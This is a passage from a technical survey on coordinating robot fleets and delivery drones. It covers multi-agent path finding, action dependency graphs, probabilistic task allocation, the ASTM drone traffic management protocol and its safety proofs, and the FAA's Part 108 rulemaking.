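Every conflict can double the number of nodes. Sharon and colleagues' upper bound is 2 raised to the product of the number of cells and the optimal cost, which for the small grid is 2⁶³. The search generated only three nodes there, so the bound is a poor guide to easy cases, but run time does grow steeply with the number of robots. In tests on an open grid of eight by eight cells, conflict-based search took an average of 7 milliseconds for 3 robots, 2.4 seconds for 10 and 30.5 seconds for 15. The average for 15 robots understates the difficulty, because it covers only the 71 of 100 instances that all the algorithms still in the comparison solved within five minutes. For 6 robots, a standard search of the joint positions took 37 seconds, compared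 with 20 milliseconds for conflict-based search.

The shape of the floor matters as much as the number of robots. At a bottleneck, a few constraints are enough to determine which robot goes first. In an open area, two robots may each have many equally short paths, and the algorithm can end up checking many conflicting combinations. In an example with four shortest paths per robot, where all 16 combinations conflict, it examined 54 single-robot states, while the joint search examined 8 joint states.

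The algorithm can also run forever. In the five-cell corridor without a passing bay, where the robots have to swap places, it keeps adding constraints at later and later times, because a robot can always wait a little longer. The pseudocode in *Where Paths Collide* (2025), a survey of the field, ends with a line reporting that no solution exists, but in the corridor example the search never reaches it. Sharon and colleagues recommend running a separate solvability test first.

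### Planning in priority order

A faster method is to plan the robots' paths one after another. The first robot takes its shortest path and reserves each cell for the time it will be there. Every later robot treats the existing reservations as moving obstacles. Planning for k robots takes only k single-robot searches, and the merged plan is free of conflicts by construction.

It can miss solutions, however. Suppose the corridor has a passing bay beside cell 3, with A again going from cell 1 to cell 5 and B from cell 5 to cell 1. If A plans first, it drives straight through and reaches cell 3 at time 2. B also needs two steps to reach cell 3, so it can't get into the bay before A arrives, and it has no path. Likewise, A has no path if B plans first. Yet a solution of cost 11 exists, in which A waits for one step while B drives into the bay. Conflict-based search finds this solution because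 it considers constraints on both robots, whereas a robot that plans first never gives way.

A suitable floor plan removes this weakness. *Persistent and Robust Execution of MAPF Schedules in Warehouses* (Hönig, Kiesel et al., 2019) assumes a layout in which a robot parked at any permitted start or stopping place never blocks the others. Planning in priority order then always succeeds, because a robot can stay parked until every robot planned before it has arrived. The corridor violates this condition because each robot starts on the other's goal.

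### A correct plan and a late robot

The three-robot plan passes the conflict check, but a one-step delay to A can still cause a collision, even if B and C follow their plans. If A starts one step late, it is still in (1,2) at time 1, and C hits it there. If A starts on time but leaves the centre one step late, B hits it at time 2.

Small delays of this kind are normal. *From Discrete Plans to Real-World Execution* (2025) says that standard planners assume perfect execution and infinite acceleration. Real robots take time to speed up, especially under a heavy shelf, and Hönig and colleagues note that driving three metres in one go is faster than stopping after each metre. Robots following the same plan therefore get out of sync even if nothing breaks.

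One remedy is a k-robust plan, which stays free of collisions if robots are up to k steps late because it leaves each cell empty for long enough between visits. A 1-robust plan for the three robots takes 9 steps instead of 7, because C must wait one step and B two. The guarantee doesn't cover delays longer than k steps, and a robot that stops for a fallen box may be minutes late.

### Keeping the order of visits

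The more general remedy is to discard the plan's times and keep only the order in which robots visit each cell. Hönig and colleagues build an action dependency graph for this purpose. Each action in the plan is a node, and an arrow from one action to another means that the second may start only when the first has finished. Arrows link the successive actions of each robot. They also run from the action by which one robot leaves a cell to the action by which a later robot enters it. In the example there are two arrows between robots:

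- C may start moving into (1,2) only when A has finished moving from there to (2,2).
- B may start moving into (2,2) only when A has finished moving from there to (3,2).

If A stops for ten minutes at the start, B and C wait ten minutes. The six moves, made one at a time, can be interleaved in 90 ways. The graph permits 10 of these, and all 10 are safe because a robot enters a cell only after the previous robot has left it completely. This argument covers every order that respects the arrows, so there is no need to check each one separately.

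An acyclic graph, where no chain of arrows leads back to its starting point, also rules out deadlock. If some actions are unfinished, following the arrows backwards from any of them through other unfinished actions must end, because the graph is finite and has no cycle. The action at the end doesn't depend on any other unfinished action, so it can start, and when it finishes, one fewer remains. Repeating the argument shows that every robot arrives, provided every action that starts also finishes.

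Some plans pass the conflict check but still produce a cycle in the dependency graph. Four robots in a block of two by two cells can all move one cell clockwise in the same step without sharing a cell or swapping places. In the graph, each robot waits for the one ahead to leave, so none can start. Hönig and colleagues let the planner forbid such moves in advance. A 1-robust plan excludes them automatically, as *CREST* (2026) shows for robots that rearrange shelves, because each arrow in its graph leads to a later time step and no chain of arrows can return to its start.

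*A Holistic Architecture for Monitoring and Optimization of Robust Multi-Agent Path Finding* (2025) also requires 1-robust plans, but for speed. The graph keeps the original three-robot plan safe too, but B and C must now wait for A to leave a cell before they enter it. Even if no robot is late, their total travel time rises from the planned 7 steps to 9. A planner that ignores this will choose plans that take longer than it calculated.

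### What the robots have to guarantee

Hönig and colleagues assume that a robot stays close to its path, eventually finishes every action and promptly reports when it has done so. The assumptions protect different properties. If a report gets lost, the robots behind wait unnecessarily and come to a standstill, but they don't collide. If a robot reports that it has left a cell while a corner of its shelf is still there, the graph permits a collision.

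A robot that finds an obstacle stops, deletes its queued actions and asks for a new plan. Replanning took 15 seconds on average in Hönig and colleagues' simulation, so the robots continue with part of the old plan to avoid stopping the whole fleet for that long. The planner picks an action for each robot to finish before the change, then follows the arrows backwards to include every action on which these depend. The new plan starts from the positions that the robots will have reached by then. Arrows can lead from the old plan to the new one but never the other way, so joining the two creates no cycle. Planning from future positions also avoids the mistake of the slow AWS enactor, because the new plan doesn't rely on positions that have changed since planning began.

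The researchers tested the method in a simulator from Amazon Robotics with 50 robots, 600 shelves and 8 packing stations. The planner ignored the robots' limited acceleration, so their timing constantly differed from the plan, but the simulator recorded no collisions. Over 500 seconds the stations were in use 24 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent under a simple alternative in which all robots wait for the slowest before starting the next step. A second test combined 6 physical robots with 6 simulated ones. During the run, the researchers added an unexpected virtual obstacle and changed one robot's maximum speed, again without a collision. The tests mainly show that the method is practical and wastes much less time than keeping all robots in step. Neither test imposed long delays of a known length, so only the proof supports the claim that the method tolerates any finite delay.

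*Which MAPF Model Works Best for Automated Warehousing?* argues that the dependency graph is as robust as the widely used industry method, in which each robot plans independently and a reservation table prevents collisions. If so, operators' present systems already tolerate delays, and they would adopt conflict-free joint plans to reduce waiting.

### When the order becomes a bad one

A fixed order can waste time. If A breaks down at its start for ten minutes, B has to wait even though the centre cell is empty. *Receding Horizon Re-ordering of Multi-Agent Execution Schedules* (2023) describes a way to reverse such arrows during execution. Here B could go first, and A would wait for B to leave the centre.

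Reversing arrows one at a time can create a deadlock. If two robots pass through a corridor in opposite directions, and A goes first at one end while B goes first at the other, they meet in the middle. The method therefore repeatedly solves an optimisation problem, choosing the orders that minimise total travel time among those that keep the graph free of cycles. *Towards Holistic Approach to Robust Execution of MAPF Plans* (2025) proposes three responses to delay, from mildest to most drastic: changing only the timing, this kind of reordering, and computing new paths.

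Action dependency graphs for large fleets contain many unnecessary arrows. If A, B and C visit a cell in turn, the arrows from A to B and from B to C already keep C behind A, so a direct arrow from A to C only adds messages. *Streamlining the Action Dependency Graph Framework* (2024) reports that such redundant arrows increase communication and memory use, and proves that the graph can omit all waiting actions without affecting correctness.

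Planning is now fast enough for about a thousand robots. *Real-Time Kinodynamic Multi-Agent Motion Planning* (2026) presents two planners that account for the robots' physical motion. In an empty hall, both solved every instance with 1,018 robots, in a median time of 0.7 seconds. In a warehouse with racks, one of them planned 1,082 robots in 8.7 seconds and solved 19 of 20 instances. The researchers also ran such plans in a physics simulator. This makes the assumption about acceleration much less of a concern, although one run tests only one set of timings.

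Congestion is now the greater problem. In the rack warehouse with 271 robots, the last robot took 1.5 times the theoretical minimum time to arrive. With 1,082 robots, it took 3.5 times the minimum under one planner and 4.6 times under the other, because robots waited for one another more often. All of these plans pass the conflict check, regardless of how long the robots wait.

### Robots that may break down for good

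The proof that every robot arrives fails if one of them never finishes an action. Faruq (2021), in *Verified Multi-Robot Planning Under Uncertainty*, gives the example of a warehouse robot whose battery runs out, and asks whether the others can take over its work and whether the operator knows that this can happen. No plan can guarantee success in such a case, but a verifier can compute how likely success is by using probabilistic model checking, which calculates the probability that a system's runs satisfy a property. According to the survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025), researchers increasingly use it to generate a robot's behaviour as well as to check existing behaviour.

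Faruq, Lacerda and colleagues (2018), in *Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning Under Uncertainty*, applied it to teams that must divide up tasks. They model each robot as a Markov decision process. This is related to Bernstein and colleagues' model but simpler, because it has only one agent and that agent sees the whole state. The function δ(s, a, s′) gives the probability that action a leads from state s to state s′. One state is a failure state that the robot can't leave.

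Temporal formulas specify the tasks. For example, F (v₅ ∧ F v₄) means "visit location 5 and afterwards location 4". A safety formula such as G ¬v₇ forbids a location to the whole team. Faruq, Lacerda and colleagues (2024), in *A Framework for Simultaneous Task Allocation and Planning under Uncertainty*, describe the fullest version of the method:

1. **Local models.** Combine each robot's model with small automata that record which tasks are complete and whether the team has broken the safety formula.
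2. **Team model.** Place the robots in a sequence. Before starting any task or after completing one, a robot can pass the remaining tasks to the next robot. Solving this model yields both an allocation of tasks and a policy for each robot.
3. **Merging.** Let all robots act at once. Each assumes that those before it will complete the tasks they are most likely to complete, since otherwise two robots might set out for the same one.
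4. **Checking.** Build the joint model only for states that the merged policies can reach, and compute the team's results there.
5. **Replanning.** Find the states in which the team has no further actions, for instance after a failure. Starting with the most probable, plan again from each of them.

The team model is smaller than a full joint model because it adds the robots' states together instead of multiplying them. For four robots, 123 locations and four simple tasks, the team model has about 4 × 123 × 2⁴ = 7,872 states, leaving out failures, while the joint model has about 123⁴ × 2⁴, or 3.7 billion. The team model still grows exponentially with the number of tasks, so long task lists remain computationally demanding.

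The guarantee improves as replanning proceeds. Suppose two robots have one delivery each. Robot 1 completes its delivery with probability 0.95 and robot 2 with probability 0.9, and either can complete the other's delivery with probability 0.8. The best initial allocation succeeds with probability 0.95 × 0.9 = 0.855. Robot 2 is more likely to be the only one to fail, with probability 0.95 × 0.1 = 0.095. Letting robot 1 take over adds 0.095 × 0.8 = 0.076, for a total of 0.931. Planning for the failure of robot 1 adds another 0.05 × 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.036, which gives 0.967. If the operator stops the computation early, the reported figure underestimates the probability of success.

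The 2018 version maximised the probability that the team completes every task. A single closed door can reduce that probability to zero under every policy, which leaves the planner no basis for choosing between them. The 2024 version therefore maximises the expected number of tasks the team completes before it breaks the safety formula. Other probabilities, such as that of completing a particular task, can be computed afterwards from the same policies.

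In 2018 the researchers compared the method with solving the full joint model, for two robots on a map with 30 locations:

| Tasks | States, team model | States, joint model | Time, team model | Time, joint model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 480 | 7,200 | 0.09 s | 1.17 s |
| 5 | 1,920 | 28,800 | 0.12 s | 11.96 s |
| 7 | 7,680 | 115,200 | 0.51 s | 195.55 s |
| 9 | 30,720 | 460,800 | 4.40 s | 3,218.47 s |

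Both methods gave the same probability of success in these experiments, although the sequential method doesn't guarantee the best policy. Its result can depend on the order of the robots, as in priority planning.

By 2024 Faruq and colleagues were comparing their method with an auction in which robots bid for tasks one at a time, because the joint model became infeasible beyond three robots on a map with 100 locations. On simulated warehouses and grids, mostly with four robots and four tasks, their method was usually faster than the auction and completed about as many tasks on average. It was up to about ten times faster when robots could fail almost anywhere, because the auction had to replan more often. The auction was faster when there were few possible failures or when the robots worked in a small office.

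The computed probabilities are only as accurate as the failure rates engineers supply. The model multiplies the robots' individual probabilities at each step, which would be misleading if a single wireless fault could stop several robots at once. It also assumes that communication is perfect and that the robots act in sync.

For a warehouse, the most important omission is collisions, which Faruq and colleagues leave to separate motion-planning software, assuming that robots can find their way around one another. Their model therefore treats a breakdown in a narrow aisle as the loss of one robot, but in the dependency graph that robot can hold up every other robot due to pass through its cell. The two guarantees can't simply be combined, because the graph's guarantee depends on no robot stopping for good, and the probabilistic model's guarantee depends on a stopped robot never being in the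 way. Faruq and colleagues leave collisions to future work and suggest treating them as further states from which the team replans.

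## Delivery drones of competing operators, which share their flight plans

Competing drone delivery companies fly over the same neighbourhoods but keep their planning software private, so no single program can compare and replan all their flights, as one can for a warehouse operator's robots. In the suburbs of Dallas, Wing and Flytrex share airspace by publishing where and when each drone will fly. Each company plans alone and compares every new plan with the other's before take-off. This is hybrid planning with a very small central step, in which a shared directory refuses a plan if the company submitting it hasn't seen the latest versions of the plans nearby.

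### Volumes instead of routes

The companies follow F3548-21, a technical standard that ASTM published in 2021 as *Standard Specification for UAS Traffic Management (UTM) UAS Service Supplier (USS) Interoperability*. UAS stands for unmanned aircraft system. Under the standard, each operator works through a provider, a software service that manages the operator's plans and exchanges data with other providers.

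A plan consists of one or more volumes, each a block of airspace with a start time and an end time. The start time is the earliest the drone could enter the block, and the end time is the latest it could leave. Two plans conflict if a volume from one and a volume from the other share at least one point in space and overlap in time.

Suppose a drone flies at 15 metres per second and expects to enter a block 60 metres long at 12:00:30 and leave four seconds later. If wind or a late departure could shift it by ten seconds either way, its volume lasts from 12:00:20 to 12:00:44. A rival's drone that expects to enter the same block at 12:00:50, with the same speed and uncertainty, needs a volume from 12:00:40 to 12:01:04. The two plans conflict, although the second drone would normally enter 16 seconds after the first had left.

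The width and height of a volume depend on how accurately the drone can determine its position and follow its path, so an operator with better equipment can reserve less airspace. Only the provider that builds the volume needs to know these details. ASTM notes that if companies exchanged plain routes instead, every provider would need a detailed and consistent understanding of every other operator's aircraft. A volume thus serves as a guarantee in the sense of assume-guarantee reasoning, since competitors can rely on it without knowing how the drone stays inside. The guarantee isn't absolute, because the standard requires a drone to stay inside its volumes for a specified percentage of the flight time and to leave them only rarely.

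### From a new plan to take-off

A new flight goes through the following steps:

1. The provider builds the volumes for the flight.
2. It asks the directory which other plans are nearby. For each plan, the directory stores only a reference, with an approximate location, a version number and the provider to contact. Because the locations are coarse, the directory never misses a real intersection but sometimes lists a plan that is merely close.
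3. The provider fetches the exact volumes of each listed plan from the provider that manages it. The current version number comes with them.
4. It compares these volumes with its own. If there is a conflict that the rules don't allow, it changes its plan and returns to step 2.
5. It submits the plan to the directory together with the version numbers of all the nearby plans. If a number is missing or out of date, the directory rejects the plan.
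6. Otherwise the plan is accepted and receives its own version number. The provider then notifies any others that have asked for news about the area.
7. Before take-off, the provider activates the plan, again with a complete list of current version numbers.

A version number is a unique string that changes whenever a provider modifies the plan. The list in step 5 is therefore evidence that the provider has seen the current state of the airspace. An automated test from InterUSS, a software project that tests such systems, submits a plan that overlaps an existing one but omits the existing plan's version number. The request must fail, and the response must contain the conflicting plan.

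The table shows what happens when providers P and Q plan conflicting flights at the same time. Plan A is already in the directory, with version number a1.

| Step | Provider P | Provider Q | Version numbers in the directory |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Fetches plan A and finds no conflict | Fetches plan A and finds no conflict | a1 |
| 2 | Submits its plan with a1, which the directory accepts | | a1, p1 |
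| 3 | | Submits its plan with a1, which the directory rejects because p1 is missing | a1, p1 |
| 4 | | Fetches P's volumes, finds the conflict and postpones its flight | a1, p1 |
| 5 | | Submits the new plan with a1 and p1, which the directory accepts | a1, p1, q1 |

At step 3, Q relies on an outdated check, as the slow AWS enactor did, but the directory detects this. This protection works only if the directory compares the version numbers and records the plan in one indivisible step. The protection must also hold when several copies of the directory run at once for reliability, so the standard requires the copies to be synchronised.

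When the rules forbid all conflicts, the protocol ensures that no two accepted plans conflict, as long as every provider compares plans correctly. If two accepted plans did conflict, the provider whose plan the directory accepted later would have supplied the current version number of the other plan. It would therefore have had the other plan's volumes and should have found the conflict. The directory doesn't compare the exact volumes itself, so a fault in one provider's comparison could let a conflicting plan through. Verifying the approval step would require examining the directory and every provider's comparison code, but none of the planning software.

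The standard covers how providers detect conflicts but lets them choose how to resolve them. Where the rules forbid conflicts between flights of equal priority, the flight planned first keeps its airspace. A later flight may then find no route, as can happen with planning in priority order in a warehouse. ASTM sets no fairness requirements in this version and only requires providers to log data that could inform later versions. An operator that reserves large volumes early could therefore prevent rivals from flying without breaking the protocol.

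Some flights can also override others. *SDD v2.0 PRD* (Lamprecht), a draft document for the operator DroneUp, describes rules for shared US airspace that the company had to comply with by 6 March 2026. The rules introduce a low and a high priority level, and a high-priority plan may conflict with a low-priority one even if the low-priority drone is already flying. Operators have to justify their use of the high level to a committee. Under these rules, the invariant "no two accepted plans overlap" no longer holds for the whole system, and someone has to resolve each permitted overlap after the directory has accepted the plans.

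### When a drone leaves its plan

Each plan is always in one of five states:

| State | Meaning | Must the plan avoid forbidden conflicts? |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted | The provider has published the plan, but the operator isn't using it yet | Yes |
| Activated | The operator is using the plan | Yes |
| Nonconforming | The drone is outside its volumes, or the operator tried to start too early or too late | No |
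| Contingent | The drone can no longer follow its plan | No |
| Ended | The operator has finished with the plan, and the provider deletes it | Does not apply |

The provider usually detects a departure by comparing the drone's position reports with its planned volumes. If no reports arrive for longer than a set time, the provider treats the drone as nonconforming and adds volumes that cover where it may go. These may overlap other plans, and the directory accepts them without a list of version numbers, because rejecting them would not return the drone to its plan.

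The provider also notifies others whose flights are affected, and they can request the drone's position if it is available. Any new plan must avoid both the original and the extra volumes. The operator of a flight already in progress decides whether to replan, avoid the drone in flight or do something else. If the drone returns to its volumes, the provider removes the extra ones and the plan becomes Activated again. If it stays outside for too long, the plan becomes Contingent and can only end. In the worst case, the provider must reserve all the airspace the drone could still reach.

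When a warehouse robot stops unexpectedly, the robots behind it can wait, but drones in the air have less time to react, and some can't hover. This part of the protocol is a runtime monitor that issues warnings, but it can't guarantee that the other drones will react quickly enough.

Another service in the standard measures how well each operator's drones stay in their volumes over time. A poor record may mean that the operator makes its volumes too small. This check is important because everyone else relies on those volumes. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) tested elements of the standard in a field trial, and its *UFT Final Report* listed this service among the gaps needing further work.

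### One condition on the manager and one on each drone

*SkyTrakx* (Hsieh, Sibai et al., 2020) proves the safety of a simpler protocol in which one airspace manager stores all the volumes and compares them. A drone's reservation is a sequence (R₁, T₁), …, (Rₖ, Tₖ), where each R is a region of airspace and each T is a time. The drone keeps to its reservation if it stays in Rᵢ from Tᵢ until Tᵢ₊₁, and in the final region Rₖ from Tₖ onwards. A reservation is therefore a set of points in space and time, and two reservations are disjoint if they have no point in common.

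The manager keeps a record Mᵢ of everything drone i has reserved. Three kinds of message can pass between them:

- **Request.** The drone asks for a reservation C. If C is disjoint from the records of all other drones, the manager adds it to Mᵢ.
- **Reply.** The manager sends Mᵢ to the drone, whether or not it has added C. The drone sets off only if Mᵢ contains all of C. Otherwise it releases C and tries again.
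- **Release.** The drone gives up airspace it no longer needs, and the manager removes it from Mᵢ.

Let Lᵢ be the reservation that drone i is currently following. The proof that these never overlap has three steps:

1. The manager's records are always disjoint: Mᵢ ∩ Mⱼ = ∅ for any two drones i and j. A request adds only airspace that no other drone has reserved, a reply changes nothing, and a release only makes a record smaller.
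2. Each drone's own copy stays within its record: Lᵢ ⊆ Mᵢ. The drone copies Mᵢ when it receives a reply. When it releases airspace, it first removes the airspace from its own copy and then informs the manager.
3. It follows that Lᵢ ∩ Lⱼ = ∅. If each drone stays within its reservation, no two drones are ever in the same place at the same time.

Hsieh and colleagues extend the argument to delayed messages, provided each sender's messages arrive in the order they were sent. Without this condition, step 2 can fail. Suppose a drone releases a volume and soon requests it again, but the request arrives first. The manager replies that the drone holds the volume, and the drone sets off. Then the old release arrives, and the manager deletes the volume from its record. Another drone can now reserve airspace that the first is still using.

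Safety is a property of all the drones together, but the proof reduces it to one condition on the manager (the volumes it records never overlap) and one on each drone (it stays in its volume). The verifier therefore doesn't have to examine each pair of drones separately, and a fleet of 100 drones has 4,950 pairs. The proof doesn't need a cutoff, because neither condition depends on the number of drones. It also isn't circular, because no drone's guarantee depends on another drone meeting its own.

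The researchers proved step 1 automatically with a proof tool called Dione, and the rest by hand because Dione doesn't support continuous time. They leave open how several managers could coordinate while preserving safety and liveness. Their proof therefore doesn't directly cover the ASTM protocol, in which many providers share the manager's work, although the protocol's version numbers serve much the same purpose as the manager's indivisible check.

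### Bounding where a drone can be

The condition on each drone concerns continuous dynamics. Reachability analysis computes a set that contains every position the drone could reach within a given period. If a drone starts at 0 metres and flies in a straight line at between 9 and 11 metres per second, after 10 seconds it is between 90 and 110 metres from the start. Between 8 and 10 seconds, it could be anywhere from 72 metres (9 × 8) to 110 metres (11 × 10).

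An operator could reserve the whole stretch from 0 to 110 metres for all 10 seconds, or a separate region for each two-second period. With separate regions, the 30-metre mark is reserved only from 2 to 4 seconds, so another drone can cross there during the rest of the 10 seconds. The shorter periods are equally safe if the speed limits are correct, but the manager must compare more regions.

Real aircraft tilt, overshoot and drift in the wind, so a simple formula isn't enough. Hsieh and colleagues used DryVR, a tool that estimates from simulated flights how strongly small differences at the start affect the later path. It then surrounds a flight with a tube that should contain all flights that start similarly. They applied it to models of a four-rotor drone and a fixed-wing aircraft. The fixed-wing model couldn't hold its altitude precisely while circling, so it had to reserve a taller volume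 of airspace.

Because DryVR learns from examples, its guarantee is probabilistic. The manager's condition has a proof, but the evidence for the drones' condition shows only that violations are unlikely in simulation. The analysis does not cover hardware failures. The same tubes can also serve as a runtime monitor that warns when a drone is about to leave its volume.

The researchers compared large, long reservations with small, short ones in simulation. These are the results for ten drones, with times in simulated seconds:

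| Route | Time, large volumes | Time, small volumes | Regions checked per second, large volumes | Regions checked per second, small volumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrow corridor | 95 | 42 | 13 | 35 |
| Shared loop | 486 | 169 | 18 | 91 |

Small volumes let the drones finish the loop almost three times as fast, but require about five times as much checking. A computer can easily check even 91 regions per second, so an operator has good reason to prefer small volumes. The simulation on the more realistic city map included only two drones, because that map needed more computing power.

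### Whether every drone gets to fly

The safety proof would still hold if the manager rejected every request. To prove liveness, Hsieh and colleagues must also assume that no drone's route passes through another drone's final region. Otherwise, a drone that has landed could block another drone forever, because the landed drone's reservation never ends.

Under this assumption, a drone can always get approval by postponing its plan, much as a parked warehouse robot can wait until the others have arrived. Let δ₀ be the latest time at which any other drone is due to reach its final region. If the drone delays its whole plan by at least δ₀, its route avoids all airspace still reserved, so the manager must approve the plan.

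This guarantee is limited because the proof uses the manager's records from a single moment. If rivals keep reserving airspace before the drone's new request arrives, δ₀ keeps growing, and the proof doesn't rule out this continuing indefinitely. Waiting is also much easier for a drone on the ground than for one that has to circle while its battery drains. In the simulations, every drone had its own landing place, which satisfied the assumption.

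### How quickly aircraft learn about accepted plans

Some designs have no central manager or directory. *Formal Guarantees of Timely Progress for Distributed Knowledge Propagation* (Paul, Patterson and Varela, 2021) studies aircraft that coordinate by sending messages to one another. The aircraft already permitted to use an airspace are its owners. A newcomer computes a plan that avoids theirs and asks them for admission. Since newcomers ignore one another's proposals, the owners can admit only one at a time. After each admission, all the aircraft concerned need to learn the new set of owners before any aircraft makes another plan.

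It isn't enough for every aircraft to know the new set. Each must also know that all the others know it, or it can't rely on them to avoid the newly admitted aircraft. The protocol achieves this in two rounds:

1. An aircraft that knows the new set sends it to all the others, and each confirms that it has learned it.
2. When all the confirmations have arrived, the sender tells everyone that everyone knows the set, and each aircraft acknowledges this.

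With R recipients, this takes 4R messages. The researchers had earlier proved that the process eventually finishes under suitable conditions, but an aircraft needs to know how long it will take to decide how far ahead to plan. No fixed time limit is possible if a message can take arbitrarily long, so they proved a probabilistic limit and checked the proof with the Athena proof assistant.

In the model, aircraft carry copies of a message, and the first to come within range of the recipient delivers it. If any two aircraft meet at an average rate λ and M aircraft have a copy, the probability that the message arrives within time t is 1 − e^(−λMt). For example, if two aircraft meet once a minute on average and 30 have a copy, the average delay is two seconds. The model also adds a random processing delay for each message.

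Suppose that the total transmission time is at most three seconds with probability 0.99, and the total processing time is at most two seconds with probability 0.99. If the two delays are independent, their sum is at most five seconds with probability at least 0.99 × 0.99, or about 98 per cent. An aircraft could then limit itself to plans that start more than five seconds ahead, so that its plans would rarely be obsolete before the other aircraft learned of them.

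The result assumes that messages arrive reliably, that aircraft never send false information, and that delays are independent of one another. Interference that slows many messages at once would violate the last assumption. Paul and colleagues want to update the model's parameters with measurements made during flight, which would help if conditions change slowly.

The ASTM protocol is less sensitive to delays in sharing accepted plans. A provider with outdated information can't add a new plan to the directory, so a delay usually leads to a rejected request. Delays matter much more when a drone leaves its planned volumes, because others then have less time to react.

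### What simulations and the Dallas flights show

The SkyTrakx proof assumes that drones never leave their volumes, but the ASTM standard permits occasional departures. Simulations can estimate how much protection remains when drones do leave. *Safety Assessment of UTM Strategic Deconfliction*, by Evans, Egorov Nova and colleagues, reports such simulations by Airbus and the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory. Strategic deconfliction means removing conflicts between plans before flight, or well before the aircraft would meet. In the simulations, software delayed each new flight's departure until its plan fitted around the existing ones.

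The researchers simulated simple out-and-back flights and a more realistic mixture of deliveries and inspections over Denver. They added random errors to the drones' speed, heading and altitude, and varied the traffic density and the share of operators taking part. They counted a collision when two drones came within 3 metres of each other horizontally.

Collisions became so rare with deconfliction that the researchers estimated them indirectly. They counted how often drones came within 42.5 metres of each other, the average width of a volume, and multiplied this by the share of such encounters that ended in a collision in simulations without deconfliction. The estimate is reliable only if that share is about the same when the plans are conflict-free, which is plausible but hard to confirm when collisions are so rare.

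According to *Strategic Deconfliction Increases Operational Safety in Simulation*, a summary from Airbus's innovation centre Acubed, deconfliction reduced mid-air collisions by 99 per cent when participation was high and drones kept to their plans 95 per cent of the time. A rough calculation gives a lower figure. If two drones are each outside their planned volumes 5 per cent of the time, independently, at least one is outside for 1 − 0.95², or nearly 10 per cent, of the time. Deconfliction would then prevent only about 90 per cent of collisions if a drone outside its volume were in as much danger as one without a plan. The simulated result is better, probably because most departures are too small to reach another drone. A storm could push many drones far out of their volumes at once, but the study didn't include weather.

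When only 75 per cent of flights took part, the benefit of deconfliction fell by 25 per cent in the simple scenario and by 41 per cent in the realistic one. The realistic result is close to the 44 per cent loss expected if drones met at random and deconfliction protected a pair only when both took part, because it would then cover 0.75², or 56 per cent, of encounters. ASTM estimates that deconfliction makes collisions 100 to 1,000 times less likely, and also identifies participation and departures from plan as the main variables.

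The evidence from actual flights comes mainly from the operators. Wing and Flytrex began coordinating in May 2025, according to *Flytrex and Wing Report Zero Airspace Conflicts for Multi-Operator Drone Delivery* (McNabb, 2026). Flytrex's announcement, published by sUAS News as *Flytrex scales shared airspace framework for drone deliveries* (2026), says the two companies made about 8,000 deliveries in shared airspace at Little Elm and Wylie in January and February 2026. They flew at the same time on 30 of 31 active days. In Wylie, a Wing base is 1.36 miles from the centre of Flytrex's area. Flytrex reports that the system deconflicted all the plans and that there were no airspace conflicts.

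This is good evidence that rival companies can run the protocol every day at a useful scale, but much weaker evidence about collisions. In the standard, a conflict is an overlap between plans, which the protocol exists to prevent. Two drones with plans that do not overlap can still come dangerously close if one leaves its planned volume. The announcement does not report how often drones left their volumes or how close they came to each other. Even if "no conflicts" meant "no collisions", 8,000 flights would be too few to demonstrate a very low risk. If n independent flights produce no collisions, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/n at the 95 per cent confidence level, which here is one collision in roughly 2,700 flights.

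Much more data should now be available. *Scaling up drone operations*, from CANSO, an association of air traffic service providers, reports that US drone traffic management supported 500,000 flights in the first five months of 2026. If operators published how often drones left their planned volumes and how far apart they passed, researchers could test the simulations directly.

### Aircraft that have not filed a plan

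Companies disagree about whether checking flight plans before takeoff is enough. In October 2026, Aviation Week's *Drone Traffic Growth Raises Low-Altitude Deconfliction Challenges* reported that Wing and the helicopter manufacturer Robinson differed over strategic deconfliction, which is done before flight, and dynamic deconfliction, which resolves conflicts as they arise in flight.

Reinaldo Negron, Wing's head of drone traffic management, defends the present system in the CANSO article. US drones fly below 400 feet, which keeps them apart from most other aircraft. About 100,000 flights a month already overlap with those of other operators, and Negron considers existing drones and services ready for commercial scale. The formal argument supports part of this position, because two drones that both take part and stay in their volumes can't collide, however dense the traffic becomes.

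The case for avoidance in flight starts with aircraft that don't meet those conditions. A rescue helicopter may fly below 400 feet without an entry in the directory, so comparing plans can't reveal a conflict with it. ASTM explicitly excludes crewed flights and aircraft that don't take part, unless an authorised body has entered the helicopter's airspace as a constraint. Even then, the provider only has to inform the drone's operator. Commercial UAV News describes a second layer of coordination during flight to handle unforeseen changes. Aviation Week's *Skypuzzler Targets Tactical Deconfliction As Drone Ops Scale* reports that the company Skypuzzler is developing a "digital air traffic controller" for this purpose. Skypuzzler argues that denser traffic will need it, but has a commercial interest in that conclusion, as Wing has in its own.

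Drones that share airspace with helicopters need some form of in-flight avoidance, because drone operators can't check their plans against an aircraft that none of them knows about. Hsieh and colleagues also regard the two methods as complementary, with planning for long range and avoidance for short range. However, separate proofs of the planning protocol and the avoidance software would not establish that the two are safe together. A drone that swerves to avoid a helicopter may leave its volume, which breaks the promise that other drones rely on, and it may enter the volume of a third aircraft. Under the ASTM standard, the plan moves to the Contingent state if the manoeuvre doesn't fit and the provider can't find a conflict-free update.

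US regulators have to decide how much responsibility falls on other aircraft. Part 108 is the FAA's proposed rule for routine drone flights beyond the operator's sight, which currently need case-by-case approval. According to the CANSO article, the FAA is considering whether to require deconfliction between drones over populated areas. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) explains that the proposal would also make crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position electronically give way to drones in some circumstances. Exceptions include aircraft arriving at or leaving airports and heliports, and flights over the most densely populated areas.

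Such a rule would give more aircraft a reason to broadcast their position. For aircraft that don't, safety would depend on the pilot noticing a small drone in time to avoid it, which neither SkyTrakx nor the ASTM protocol can check. More than half of the roughly 3,100 substantive comments on the proposal concerned right of way, according to DroneXL (2026), and the FAA reopened the comment period in January 2026 for more views on it. Ryan adds that the US Government Accountability Office later found gaps in the FAA's planning for communication and collision avoidance between drones and crewed aircraft.

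The FAA published the proposal on 7 August 2025, which gave it until 7 December 2026 to issue the final rule. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reports that the FAA sent the final rule to the White House's regulatory review office on 10 July 2026 without making the contents public. The review was still under way on 3 December, four days before the deadline.

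## Robot teams whose plans are written by language models

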